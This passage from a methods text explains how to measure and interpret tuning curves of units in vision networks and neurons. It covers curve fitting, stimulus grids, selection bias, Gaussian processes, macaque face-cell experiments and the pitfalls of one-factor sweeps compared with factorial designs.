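The half-width formula works for κ down to (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, but the paper sets the half-width to 90° whenever κ is below ln 2, or about 0.69, on the grounds that the curve then never falls to half its peak. The half-width at a κ of 0.69 is 45°, so units just below this cutoff would jump from 45° to 90°. The paper describes such units as rare, and most of the half-widths it reports lie between 15° and 40°.

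Meszéna and colleagues fit a von Mises function and a constant to each latent unit's curve, and call the unit orientation selective if the R² of the von Mises fit is higher by at least 0.5. By this criterion, 1,415 of the 1,799 units (79%) are selective. The best constant is the average response, which has an R² of 0, so the rule requires the von Mises function to explain at least half of the variance.

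That test checks the curve's shape, not how strongly orientation affects the unit. A unit whose response rises from 100 to 100.1 in a perfect bell would pass, and one with two tall peaks might fail. Some of the 384 units that failed may also be selective for orientation at untested spatial frequencies. Reporting the height of the peak relative to the unit's usual range of responses would show how strong the effect is, and testing a few more frequencies would show how many selective units were missed by using only one.

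### Peaks between the levels

A narrow peak can fall between two tested levels. If a unit's pose curve has a σ of 5° and the experimenter tests every 30°, a peak halfway between two poses raises the response at each of them by only 1% of its height. With steps of 10°, the response at the nearest pose is at least 61% of the peak, and with steps of 5°, at least 88%. Steps no wider than the narrowest σ of interest are therefore a reasonable target. Adding images around the highest response helps to locate a peak already detected in the first pass, but not one that fell between the tested levels.

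Too few levels also make the width unreliable. *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* (Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser, 2014) found in simulations of noisy cells that unrestricted fits sometimes gave a tiny width that matched two points closely and the others badly. The paper therefore keeps σ at or above half the distance between levels, limits the height of the peak to three times the largest measured response, and starts the search from five different widths. A fitted width at the lower limit shows only that the peak is too narrow for the grid to resolve.

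An experimenter can check whether the grid is fine enough by measuring the same curve with more levels. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* uses 21 hues about 17° apart to estimate how narrowly cells respond to colour, and reports similar conclusions from a set of 45.

### Two peaks and lucky peaks

Fitting a formula with one peak gives a single preferred value even if the unit has two peaks. For example, a unit might have equal peaks at poses of −30° and 30°, each with a σ of 10°. The best-fitting single Gaussian without a floor has its centre at 0° and a σ of about 42°. The fit would therefore report 0° as the preferred pose and predict half the peak response there, but the unit's response at 0° is only 2% of its peak.

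*Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* uses a test that tends to exclude cells with two preferred orientations at right angles, because tuning parameters would be meaningless for them. The test works because the two preferences cancel, so it is less likely to exclude cells whose preferences are closer together. In a network, it is safer to plot the curve or add a second Gaussian. If the second Gaussian improves predictions at held-out levels, two preferred values are needed to describe the unit.

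A different error arises when the experimenter uses the same noisy data to choose the preferred level and to measure the response there. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation tuning, averaged ten noisy trials per direction, and compared the best orientation with the one at right angles. The selectivity index was 0.58, although the true value was 0, because the "preferred" orientation was the one that happened, through noise, to have the highest average response. An index that uses the whole curve, like the one in *IRIS*, stayed much closer to zero.

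The same error can arise in a network when the experimenter averages over random scenes or a sample of objects. Suppose a unit ignores pose, and each of ten pose averages has a standard error of 0.4. The highest of the ten will on average be about 0.6 above the true value. The experimenter can avoid this error by choosing the preferred pose with half of the objects and measuring the response with the other half. The split is unnecessary if the claim concerns only the images tested.

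### Surfaces without a fixed shape

If no simple formula fits, a Gaussian process can estimate the surface from the responses alone. It assumes that similar scenes produce similar responses, and the experimenter specifies how quickly the similarity fades, often like this:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{2\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Here x and x′ are two scenes, s is the typical size of the variation in the response, and ℓᵢ is the distance over which factor i matters. The prediction for a new scene is a weighted sum of the measured responses, with a standard deviation. With an ℓ of 20° for pose and one image measured at 0°, the standard deviation is 0.25s at 5° and 0.80s at 20°. At 60° it is nearly s, so the measurement reduces the uncertainty about that pose by almost nothing.

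A Gaussian process can fit moving peaks and double peaks without special terms, but its uncertainty estimates are reliable only if the response is as smooth as the model assumes. If the length scale ℓ is 20° and the unit has a peak 5° wide between two measured poses, the process will predict a low response there and understate the uncertainty. The sharp corner produced by a rectifier also violates the smoothness assumption, which is a reason to model the unit's value before the rectifier. The standard calculation compares every pair of images, so 2,000 images are easy to handle, but 100,000 would need a table of ten billion numbers.

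### Choosing the next image

Because the model estimates where its predictions are uncertain, it can also help to choose the next image. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (Tyagi, Dukkipati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose stimuli for measuring curves that relate the strength of a nerve stimulus to the response of a muscle. After each response, the program updates the range of plausible curves and proposes the stimulus expected to narrow it most. A second version concentrates on chosen parameters, but when it targeted the threshold, it estimated the threshold no better than the version that learned the whole curve. Each proposal takes up to five seconds, which is fast enough for experiments that stimulate the human brain with magnetic pulses.

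In the five seconds it takes to choose one image adaptively, an experimenter could test 5,000 images on a vision network at a thousand images a second. A fixed set also works for every unit at once, whereas the most informative next image differs from unit to unit. Adaptive choice makes more sense when rendering is slow, when there are too many factors to cover, or when the subject is a living neuron that the experimenter can record for only an hour.

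If a surface with a fixed peak and one with a moving peak fit the existing responses about equally well, the most useful new scene for deciding between them is the one where their predictions differ most.

Images chosen this way are not a fair sample of scenes. For instance, a search for the peak collects many images with strong responses, so their average would overstate how strongly the unit responds in general. Marginal curves and variance shares should come from a separate set of random scenes, which can also serve as the held-out test for the fitted surface.

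## Face cells tested with sweeps, factorial sets and random variation

In *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) used all three designs on cells in one small area of the macaque brain. They tested combinations of face parts in a factorial design, varied the face's geometry at random, and swept single features with and without the rest of the face. For 49 cells, they measured tuning to the same feature with both sweeps and random variation, so the results show how far a conditional tuning curve (from sweeps) can differ from a marginal one (from random variation).

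### Why they used cartoons

Freiwald and colleagues recorded from 286 cells in the middle face patch, a region of the temporal lobe that they located in three monkeys with brain scans. Because 94% of the cells were selective for faces, the researchers could limit their stimuli to faces. But photographs of faces are hard to vary systematically. Cutting out the nose, for example, leaves new edges that a cell might respond to.

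A cartoon face avoids this problem because any of its parts can be left out without adding edges. The one in this study had seven parts (hair, outline, eyes, irises, eyebrows, nose and mouth), and 19 numbers, such as the distance between the eyes, specified the geometry of the whole drawing.

Testing face cells with cartoons works only if the cells respond to cartoon faces much as they do to real ones. In 66 cells, cartoon faces produced 83% of the average response to photographs of real faces, compared with 17% for other objects and 24% for isolated cartoon parts. The cells' selectivity for real faces also correlated with their selectivity for cartoons (r = 0.62).

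### Every combination of seven parts

The factorial experiment tested 33 cells with all 128 combinations of the seven parts. Between one and four parts had a significant main effect in each cell, and main effects explained 52% of the response variance on average.

Interactions between pairs of parts explained a further 18%. At least one pair interacted significantly in 78% of the cells, but no cell had more than five such pairs out of a possible 21. At the study's threshold of p < 0.005, chance alone would produce a significant pair in only about 10% of cells. Interactions were therefore common, but each cell had only a few that were strong enough to detect.

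The other 30% of the variance could come from interactions among three or more parts, from noise, or from both. If the percentages describe the 128 average responses and the 30% is all noise, noise would also account for about six of the 18 percentage points attributed to pairs.

The interactions tended to make whole faces less effective than their parts would suggest. On average, the response to the whole face was only 42% of the sum of the responses to the seven parts shown alone. Showing each part alone is a one-factor sweep from a blank screen, so adding up its results would overestimate the response to a whole face more than twofold. (If the responses include background firing, the sum counts it seven times, which would explain some of the gap.)

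Many cells also fired at their maximum rate to the whole face and to several incomplete ones, which suggests a ceiling. With a ceiling, the importance of a part depends heavily on the baseline. Take an invented cell whose response rises by 4 for each of three parts (the outline, eyes and irises) but cannot exceed 8:

| Test of the eyes | Change in response |
|---|---|
| Add the eyes to a blank screen | 4 |
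| Add the eyes to complete the face | 0 |
| Average over all four settings of the outline and irises | 3 |

Removing parts from a complete face one at a time would suggest that this cell needs none of them.

### Nineteen parameters at random

Next, the researchers varied the geometry of the complete cartoon. Each of the 19 parameters had 11 values, from −5 to +5, with the average face at 0. Every 117 ms, a computer independently drew a new value for each parameter. A full factorial design would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ faces, which would take more than 200 billion years to show at that rate. With random draws, each value of each parameter appears about 47 times a minute, however many parameters there are.

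Averaging a cell's firing after each value of a parameter gives the marginal tuning curve. The faces changed so quickly that responses to successive faces could overlap. Drawing the values independently also removes most of the effect of this overlap, since every value is followed by the same random mixture of faces. The researchers tested whether the previous value of a parameter altered the response to the current one and found a significant interaction in seven of 514 tests, compared with about 26 expected by chance.

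Of 272 cells, 90% were tuned to at least one parameter. Those cells were tuned to 2.8 parameters on average and to eight at most. Of all the cells, 59% were tuned to the face's aspect ratio and 46% to iris size, but only five cells were tuned to features of the mouth or nose.

In 62% of the curves, the response peaked at one end of the range, and in two thirds of those it was lowest at the other end. The average face is therefore a convenient baseline for a sweep, because it lies partway up the slope and the response can rise or fall from there.

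The researchers also used these recordings to measure how responses varied with pairs of parameters. For 771 pairs, they compared the measured response surface with the product of the two marginal curves and with their sum. The correlation averaged 0.89 for the product and 0.88 for the sum, a statistically significant but very small difference.

These correlations suggest that interactions between parameters were weak, but the test could have missed some. It included a pair only if the cell was tuned to both parameters separately. A cell like the invented matching unit, which responds when the light comes from the side the object faces, has two flat marginal curves and would have been excluded. The 771 pairs tested amount to only about three per cell, out of a possible 171. Each surface also averages over the other 17 parameters, which hides interactions among three or more. The original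 recordings could be used to examine the remaining pairs.

### The same feature in three settings

For the sweeps, the researchers chose one parameter to which each of 49 cells was tuned and measured its curve in three settings:

- All 19 parameters varied at random, which gives the marginal curve.
- Only the chosen parameter varied, with the other 18 fixed at their average values.
- Only the chosen parameter varied, and the parts of the face that did not change were missing.

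The curves from the first two settings had nearly the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.93. A sweep around the standard face was therefore enough to find each cell's preferred values.

Without the rest of the face, 14 of the 49 cells (29%) lost their tuning. In the other 35, the tuning curves were on average 2.2 times steeper when the rest of the face was present. Removing it also lowered the average firing rate from 14.7 to 9.3 spikes per second. Sweeping only isolated parts would have missed the tuning of those 14 cells and underestimated its strength in most of the others.

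Freiwald and colleagues call this gain modulation, meaning that the face multiplies a tuning curve without changing its shape:

$$r(a) = k + G\,g(a)$$

Here g is the shape of the curve for parameter a, G is its gain, and k is a constant. According to this account, removing the face reduces G but does not change g. The evidence is strong for the lower gain but weaker for the constant shape. Among the 35 cells that kept their tuning, the curves for isolated parts had an average correlation of only 0.66 with the curves from either of the other settings, and a few correlations were negative.

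Noise distorts shallower curves more, which would lower the correlation even if the true shape stayed the same. If noise is the only reason the first correlation is 0.93 rather than 1, and it is equally large in all three settings, a rough estimate is that a 2.2-fold drop in gain would reduce the correlation to about 0.83. The measured correlation was lower, at 0.66, which suggests that the shape changed too, at least in some cells.

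The standard face and the isolated part are both fixed baselines, but only the standard face is among the images that the marginal curve averages over, because every image in the random set was a complete face. If the researchers had also removed parts at random, the marginal curves would probably have been shallower, and measurements made with the standard face would have overstated the average strength of tuning.

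### A model with the same loss of gain

Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2017), in *A mixture of sparse coding models explaining properties of face neurons*, repeated these tests on a model with 400 face units and 400 object units. A bank of 2,400 local edge detectors supplies the input. The face units try to reconstruct this input from features learned from photographs of faces, using as few features as possible, and the object units do the same with features learned from other photographs. The model then compares the two reconstructions to estimate the probability that the image shows a face, and multiplies each face unit's response by it:

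$$\text{response} = P(\text{face} \mid \text{image}) \times y$$

Here y is the unit's response in the face reconstruction. A smooth rectifier then makes the result positive. When most of the face is missing, the probability falls and the tuning curve becomes shallower.

| | Monkey cells | Model units |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between random variation and standard face | 0.93 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Correlation between standard face and isolated part | 0.66 | 0.94–0.95 |
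| Gain with the face divided by gain without it | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Correlation of pairwise surfaces with product | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Correlation of pairwise surfaces with sum | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The model reproduces the loss of gain well, but its curves for isolated parts keep their shape much better than those of the monkey cells.

Multiplying by the probability of a face explains only part of the drop in gain. When Hosoya and Hyvärinen removed this step, the gain ratio was still 1.5, partly because a typical face unit represents more than one feature. They accept that the simpler model is also consistent with the monkey data, though less closely. The full model's curves were also slightly steeper around the standard face than under random variation, because a standard face looks more face-like than a random one. They saw a similar tendency in the monkey cells.

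### The same cartoons in trained networks

In *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, Raman and Hosoya (2020) showed 5,000 random cartoon faces to convolutional networks. Their main network was an AlexNet trained to recognize 2,622 people from photographs. They tested only units that responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects.

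In every layer, most tuning curves were ramps, as in the monkey cells. But units in the upper layers were tuned to many more parameters than the monkey cells were. Raman and Hosoya compared how the number of tuned parameters per unit was distributed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two distributions have the same shape. The similarity to the monkey data was 0.82 in the first layer and 0.49 in the seventh.

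A network has no trial-to-trial noise, so the test may detect weaker tuning in units than in cells. This cannot fully explain the difference from the monkey data, because the lower layers had no noise either and came closer to that data. The close match in the first layer doesn't make its units good models of face cells. Raman and Hosoya suggest that simple feature detectors in that layer may have passed the test for face selectivity because of incidental properties of the face images.

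A cell tuned to three parameters has three pairs that could interact, whereas a unit tuned to ten has 45, so a sweep around the standard face may not work as well for these units as it did for the monkey cells. Raman and Hosoya used only random variation for this test, so their results don't show whether it would. Sweeping all 19 parameters around the standard face would take only 191 more images.

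### Pose, lighting and background

The researchers did not vary lighting or background in the monkey experiments, and they tested pose only in limited ways. One of the 19 parameters, "face direction", moved the features sideways within the outline to suggest a turned head, and 27% of the cells were tuned to it. The researchers also turned the whole cartoon upside down.

Freiwald and colleagues repeated the random variation experiment with upright and inverted faces in 48 cells. Inversion reduced the number of significant tuning curves from 131 to 98. Tuning to the eyebrows disappeared, and tuning to the mouth appeared. They suggest that the cells compare each image with a template of an upright face. In an inverted face, the mouth is where the template has the eyes and eyebrows.

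Turning the face upside down reversed some tuning curves. One cell preferred the features near the chin in an upright face but near the forehead in an inverted one. In both cases it preferred features low in the picture, so its tuning reversed only if height is measured relative to the face. Across the cells tuned to feature height, the upright and inverted curves had a correlation of −0.50. The curves for other parameters, including iris size and the distance between the eyes, kept their shape. A sweep on an upright face would therefore predict the preferred iris size in an inverted face, but its prediction for feature height could be backwards.

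*Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* notes that cells in the middle face patch respond to particular viewpoints, so turning the head in depth may have a larger effect.

The cartoons had no shading, so they could not show how lighting affects tuning. But an earlier experiment, which Raman and Hosoya also simulated, found that cells in this patch preferred some regions of the face to be lighter than others, mostly in pairs involving the eyes or nose. Moving a lamp can reverse these contrasts, which might change a cell's gain much as removing part of the face does.

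The best evidence on backgrounds comes from the anterior face patches, where Waidmann and colleagues crossed photographs of monkeys with scenes and found very little interaction between the two. Gain was also better preserved there than in the middle patch. For cells selective for the eyes, mouth or outer face, the average response to each version of the preferred part predicted the response to a whole monkey with a slope near 1. Eyes-selective cells responded about as strongly to isolated eyes as to eyes in a face, while the other two groups slightly preferred some combinations. The need for a surrounding face therefore seems to vary between areas, though differences between photographs and cartoons may also contribute.

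Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested a still larger change of context, from faces to other objects. They recorded responses to more than 1,000 photographs of each, described every image by 60 numbers calculated from AlexNet's activity, and modelled each cell's response as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights fitted to faces were almost unrelated to those fitted to objects. For the first number, which captures the most variation among the images, the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.16.

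The weights for faces also changed with time. They resembled the weights for objects until about 100 ms after the image appeared, and then 62% of the cells in the middle patch clearly reversed their preference along the two main dimensions. The weights for objects stayed the same. Averaging over the whole response had mixed the two phases. A tuning curve for these cells therefore has to be reported with a time window as well as a baseline. A unit in a purely feedforward network such as AlexNet needs no time window, because it gives only one response to each image.

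## When one-factor sweeps mislead about what a unit encodes

Suppose an experimenter turns a van in front of the camera, and a unit's response rises from 3 in the front view to 8 in the side view. Concluding from this sweep that the unit encodes pose takes three premises:

1. The response changed along this sweep.
2. It changes in a similar way from other baselines.
3. The change in pose caused it, rather than some property of the picture that changes along with pose.

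A network's recorded responses contain no noise, so they are enough to check the first premise. A factorial design tests the second by repeating the pose sweep under every combination of light and background. Varying only pose, light and background cannot test the third.

### Pose or outline?

Turning a van also changes its outline and its shading. Suppose the unit really responds to the width of the outline. Write w(pose) for that width and g for the unit's response to it:

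$$f(\text{pose}, \text{light}, \text{background}) = g\big(w(\text{pose})\big)$$

The right-hand side is a function of pose, so "it responds to width" and "it responds to pose" predict the same response to every image in the design. A full factorial would show a main effect of 5 for pose and no interactions, which looks like ideal evidence for pose tuning. To separate the two accounts, the experimenter has to render pictures in which the side view is not the wider one, such as by enlarging the front view of the van or by turning a flat television instead of the van. The flat controls in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* apply the same idea to shading.

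Ding measured how well simple image properties can stand in for a scene factor. Ding gave a small network only measurements of two spheres and their shadows, such as their areas and positions. On new camera paths within the range used for fitting, the network recovered the viewing direction to within 2.4° on average, as accurately as readouts from the hidden features of large vision models. Outside that range its error rose to 63°, while the readouts from seven of the eight models stayed within about 8°. The two explanations of the readouts' success could therefore be distinguished only outside the fitted range, where their predictions differed. But with cylinders, whose visible tops also change with the camera's height, the readouts from both models that Ding tested failed outside the range too.

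"Encodes" can also mean that the rest of the network uses the unit's response as a record of the factor. No set of images can establish this, so the experimenter has to change the activity itself. Ding did this in PixArt-α, a text-to-image network in which viewing direction corresponds to a plane in the features of one block. Removing the plane raised the error of the direction decoded at the next block from 7° to 37°, so later processing depended on it. But when Ding set the plane during image generation to turn the view by 90° and 180°, the view in the generated picture moved by at most 7°.

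Most conclusions from sweeps are more specific than "encodes". Five of them are common, and each can go wrong in its own way. (The units below are invented.)

### "It is tuned to light direction"

Varying only the direction of light can produce a clear peak in the responses of a unit that has no preference for any direction. For example, a unit's response might be ten times the object's average brightness. Light from the front reaches more of the visible surface than light from the side, so moving the lamp from left to front to right gives brightnesses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 and responses of 3, 6 and 3. The peak may well be at the front for other objects and backgrounds too.

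Two more images, with the lamp's power doubled at the left and right positions, reveal the mistake. If the lamp is the only light source, all three images are then equally bright, and the unit's response to each is 6.

A single change in a noiseless unit's response when only the lamp moves proves the modest claim that the response depends on lamp position in some scene. The general claim is safe over the baselines where the curve keeps its shape, and against explanations based on image properties that the experimenter has equalized. Nobody can equalize every property, so a careful experimenter reports which ones stayed constant.

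### "It prefers bright objects"

Now take a unit that responds to contrast, with a response of ten times the difference in brightness between object and background, whichever is brighter:

| | Dark object (0.2) | Grey object (0.5) | Bright object (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background (0.1) | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Bright background (0.9) | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A sweep on the dark background shows a preference for bright objects, and a sweep on the bright background shows the opposite. After a sweep on one background, two images on the other, one of the dark object and one of the bright, are enough to reveal the reversal. Detecting a peak that only shifts with the baseline, such as the pose curve that moves with the light, usually takes a whole second sweep. A sweep finds the same preferred value at every baseline if the factors add, or if they multiply and the other factor's contribution stays positive.

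Reversals of this kind occur in the retina. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, flashed photographs at mouse retinas, adding a different faint checkerboard each time. Averaging the checkerboards, weighted by the number of spikes each evoked, showed whether a cell preferred more or less light around that photograph. About 14% of the cells preferred brightening on one photograph and dimming on another, although all the photographs had the same average brightness and contrast. For about 86%, the preferences agreed across photographs and with a standard test. A sweep from one photograph would therefore have given most cells the right label, but testing more photographs could only raise the share that reverse. The researchers found that the cells' responses still carried reliable information about contrast, much as in the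 table.

The relevant baseline can extend beyond the part of the image that drives a cell. *Retinal Ganglion Cells Can Rapidly Change Polarity from Off to On* (Geffen, de Vries and Meister, 2007) reports that, in the salamander retina, shifting the part of the image far outside a cell's receptive field switched many cells from preferring dimming to preferring brightening for about 100 ms. Distant pixels usually can't reach a unit in an early layer of a convolutional network, but they can in a vision transformer because its patches exchange information from the first block.

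Even without a reversal, a sweep can suggest the wrong kind of preference. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the firing of neurons in monkey visual cortex to guide an image generator towards pictures that excited those neurons. They then moved away from the final picture along 10 to 20 separate directions in the generator's image space. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the tuned curves were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps, compared with 25% and 36% when it had not. A ramp can be one side of a bell-shaped curve whose peak lies elsewhere, so it shows a preference for more of a factor only over the range tested.

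### "It is invariant to lighting"

Suppose shape and lighting add up inside a unit whose output cannot exceed 10:

| | Light from left | Light from front | Light from right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred shape, before the ceiling | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Preferred shape, response | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weaker shape, response | 5 | 9 | 5 |

At its peak the unit is saturated, so it looks perfectly invariant to lighting. With the weaker shape, moving the lamp nearly doubles the response. A rectifier has no ceiling, but other common functions do, including the sigmoid. It maps every score to a value between 0 and 1, and raising the score from 8 to 12 raises the output only from 0.9997 to 0.99999. Recording the value before the ceiling is applied reveals the effect of lighting without new images. If only the output is available, two images of the weaker shape with the lamp in different positions are enough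 to reveal it here.

A strong response is therefore a good starting point for a sweep only if the unit can still respond more strongly. A response that is too weak is also a problem. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, 51.8% of the directions showed significant tuning after a successful search, compared with 23.6% after an unsuccessful one. These figures come from different recordings, and poor signals may have spoiled both the search and the tuning curves in some of them, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap. The best baselines for a claim of invariance are those from which the response can either rise or fall.

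Optimizing the baseline can also produce tolerance by itself. Elumalai and colleagues report that their model V4 neuron tolerates moderate rotations of an object whose surface they had adjusted to excite it. Once small movements of the surface no longer increase the response, a small rotation will not change the response much, because it is one such movement. Any neuron would therefore show some tolerance to small rotations, and only tolerance to larger ones is informative.

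A ceiling would also affect the half-rise contrast that Lima and colleagues measure at each unit's preferred grating. The unit would reach half of its total rise at a lower contrast with that grating than with gratings at other orientations, so the measured value applies to the preferred grating and not to the unit as a whole.

A readout can be invariant to each of several factors separately but not to all of them together. In Ding's scenes, for cameras within the fitted range, readouts from PixArt-α stayed accurate when only the shape, lighting, colours or floor varied. They lost accuracy when everything varied at once. Part of the loss may come from fitting each readout on only 33 scenes, which is few for separating viewing direction from so many appearances.

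The verdict is safe for a stated set of scenes if the factor's total share over them is zero.

### "Pose matters more than lighting"

A ranking can reverse even when no preference does. This unit multiplies a pose effect by a lighting effect:

| | Light from right | Light from left |
|---|---|---|
| Front view | 1 | 4 |
| Side view | 2 | 8 |

From the front view lit from the left, changing the pose moves the response by 4 and changing the light moves it by 3, so pose seems to matter more. But on average across the table, pose changes the response by 2.5 and light changes it by 4.5. The sweep used only three of the four images, and measuring the response to the fourth is enough to reveal the error.

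For two-level factors we can state when the ranking is safe. With main effects D and an interaction I, a sweep measures D + I or D − I for each factor. As long as both main effects are positive and larger than the interaction, every baseline gives the same ranking if

$$|D_{\text{light}} - D_{\text{pose}}| > 2\,|I|$$

In this example, the main effects differ by 2, which is less than twice the interaction (3), so a sweep from one of the four baselines can rank the factors in the wrong order. With more factors, running sweeps from random baselines is the safeguard that takes the fewest measurements, because these sweeps estimate each factor's total share. The shares and any ranking based on them hold only for the ranges tested.

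### "It responds to side views of chairs and nothing else"

Some units have two preferred stimuli with no obvious connection:

| | Side view | Front view |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 10 |

When the sweeps start from the side view of the chair, the unit stops responding if the chair is turned or replaced with a car in the same pose. Both results suggest that the unit responds only to chairs seen from the side. It also responds to the front view of the car, but the sweeps miss this because reaching that view means changing two factors at once. One-factor sweeps fail in the same way for the unit that responds when the light comes from the side the object faces, although here no single rule covers both peaks.

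One more image completes this table, but with hundreds of objects the experimenter doesn't know which image to add. Random scenes are then the smallest practical design. If the second peak occupies a fraction q of all the scenes, N random ones miss it with probability

$$(1 - q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

which falls to 5% at N = 3/q. Finding a peak that fills one scene in 1,000 takes about 3,000 images. "Nothing else" is never entirely safe. If 3,000 random scenes turn up no second peak, the experimenter can say that any such peak probably fills less than a thousandth of the scenes sampled, and can say nothing about objects outside the collection.

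Wang and Ponce report that most visual neurons respond strongly to photographs with little in common. For example, a neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. To test whether such images are unrelated, they ran their image search with two generators, one that produces textures and one that produces whole objects. For one neuron, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird with a curved neck. They also mapped which image regions predicted a neuron's firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same recording site and almost zero when they came from different sites. This supports their view that the neurons respond to small features that recur in different objects, but the correlation is low enough that some neurons could easily have two separate preferences. If they are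 right, describing a neuron by the objects it responds to will often fail, because it responds to an image property that no sweep over objects isolates.

"Nothing else" also leaves out features that lower a response. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, ran more than a million photographs through digital twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, concentrating on neurons that respond in a graded way to most images. For these neurons, the photographs that produced the weakest responses resembled one another about as much as those that produced the strongest, so the neurons had a specific suppressing feature as well as an exciting one. In recordings, the images that the models ranked lowest tended to push firing below its level for a blank screen. If a unit is usually silent after a rectifier, showing it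 the suppressing feature alone can't reveal suppression, because the response is zero, as it is to almost everything. The suppression would show up in the response to a single image with that feature next to the chair, or in the unit's value before the rectifier.

### Bars as a poor baseline

A design that crosses all its factors can still mislead if the properties it holds constant are wrong for the unit. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a University of Washington thesis, measured this in AlexNet and two later image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. Physiologists often locate a cell's receptive field with bars of light before testing anything else. Fu automated this procedure with 33,984 black or white bars that combined four lengths, three aspect ratios, eight orientations and positions across the field.

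For each unit, Fu added up the bars that each produced at least half of the strongest response, weighting each bar by the response it produced. To make a reference map, Fu took the 100 patches of photographs that excited the unit most and traced the unit's response back to the pixels responsible. A second method, which covered parts of the photographs with noise, gave almost identical reference maps.

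In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the two kinds of map had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation dropped quickly in deeper layers, and it declined similarly in VGG16. In ResNet18, agreement rose and fell from layer to layer. Fu concludes that bars are unreliable beyond the early to middle layers because they drive the units poorly. In AlexNet, the best bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best patches. No unit responded more to a bar than to its best patch, and many units gave no positive response to any bar.

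The problem was the properties held fixed, not missing combinations, because the bars already formed a crossed grid. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responded to a magenta spot near the centre of its field, but the map made with black and white bars placed the field off to one side. Coloured bars corrected that map, but the overall decline with depth remained, and Fu suggests that many units need combinations of colour, texture and shape. Fu acknowledges that the mapping method may also be partly responsible. It adds in the whole bar even if only one end excites the unit, and it sums the bars as if the unit were linear.

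An error in locating a unit's receptive field gives every later sweep a bad baseline. Fu cites Barlow and colleagues, who showed in 1964 that a neuron with no preferred direction of motion can look highly selective if the moving stimulus is off centre.

Fu's comparison with photographs is worth using with any rendered design. It divides a unit's strongest response in the design by its average response to its ten best photographs. One pass through a photograph collection is enough for every unit. If the ratio is small, the tuning curves describe the unit's behaviour far from the images that excite it most.

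### What sweeps do well

The pictures in a sweep can be laid out in a strip and inspected by eye. Neighbouring pictures differ in one scene property, so if the response drops sharply between two of them, there is only one change to investigate. Sweeps can also agree closely with averages over the whole space, as the sweeps around the standard face did in the macaque face cells.

The strongest quantitative support comes from Frey and colleagues. Without noise, their adaptive one-factor search beat orthogonal arrays at every strength of interaction, and their simulations also show how noise changes the comparison. The figures are again percentages of the possible improvement:

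| Interactions | Noise | Adaptive search | Orthogonal arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | None | 100% | 99% |
| Mild | As large as the factors' effects | 69% | 75% |
| Dominant | None | 80% | 39% |
| Dominant | As large as the factors' effects | 59% | 35% |

The search did best when both noise and interactions were limited. But its advantage over the arrays was greatest when interactions were strong, and it did worse than them only when noise was substantial and interactions were modest. Frey and colleagues recommend it for noiseless computer simulations in which the experimenter can make only about as many runs as there are factors. A network is also noiseless, but experiments on one are seldom limited to so few runs, and none of the engineering experiments behind their simulations had more than six factors.

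### Finding a setting and describing a function

One of those experiments shows why a method that succeeds in the search may not describe a unit well. Engineers used a series of detonations to spray alumina coatings and wanted the lowest possible porosity. They tested all 16 combinations of four two-level factors, one of which was the number of detonations per second. At the best settings of the other three factors, raising the rate from two to four detonations per second lowered the porosity from 2.13% to 1.02%, the lowest value in the experiment. Averaged over all eight settings of the other three, the same change raised the porosity from 4.7% to 6.3%, with increases in five of the eight.

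An adaptive search that reaches the best corner correctly chooses four detonations per second, but an engineer who then reported that faster detonation reduces porosity would be wrong for most settings. The arrays had the opposite problem because they estimated the average effect, so they chose two detonations per second and always ended at 2.13% or 2.17% porosity. In the simulations without noise, the search achieved 90% of the possible improvement and the arrays 75%.

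To describe a unit, the experimenter has to predict its response to scenes very unlike its best image, which is a different goal from finding that image. The review *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* notes that knowing a neuron's best stimulus may reveal little about what the neuron does without exploring its responses to other stimuli.

### Sweeps first, then crossing

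An experimenter can use sweeps because they are easy to read and still test whether their results generalize. In 1973, Daniel proposed a similar approach for physical experiments. It adds a few runs to a one-at-a-time sequence, first to separate the main effects from the two-factor interactions and then to estimate each interaction. With a renderer, the procedure could have four stages.

First, experimenters should sweep every factor from several baselines. One baseline should be a stimulus that produces a strong response, found by a search or among photographs. The rest should be random, preferably including some that produce intermediate responses.

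Next, check whether the curves for each factor agree. Subtract each curve's own average, so that only its shape and size remain, and call the result c_k(a) for baseline k and level a. With c̄(a) as the average over K baselines, the disagreement is

$$\frac{K}{K-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_k \sum_a \big[c_k(a) - \bar{c}(a)\big]^2}{\sum_k \sum_a c_k(a)^2}$$

With random baselines, this measure estimates the fraction of the factor's total share that comes from interactions. It is near 0 if the factor simply adds to the others, one half for pose in the unit that needs a side view and light from the left, and near 1 if the curves have nothing in common. It also helps to plot the curves. If they are all scaled copies of one shape, the preferred value is the same at every baseline, and the unit may be described well enough by multiplying that shape by a term for the other factors.

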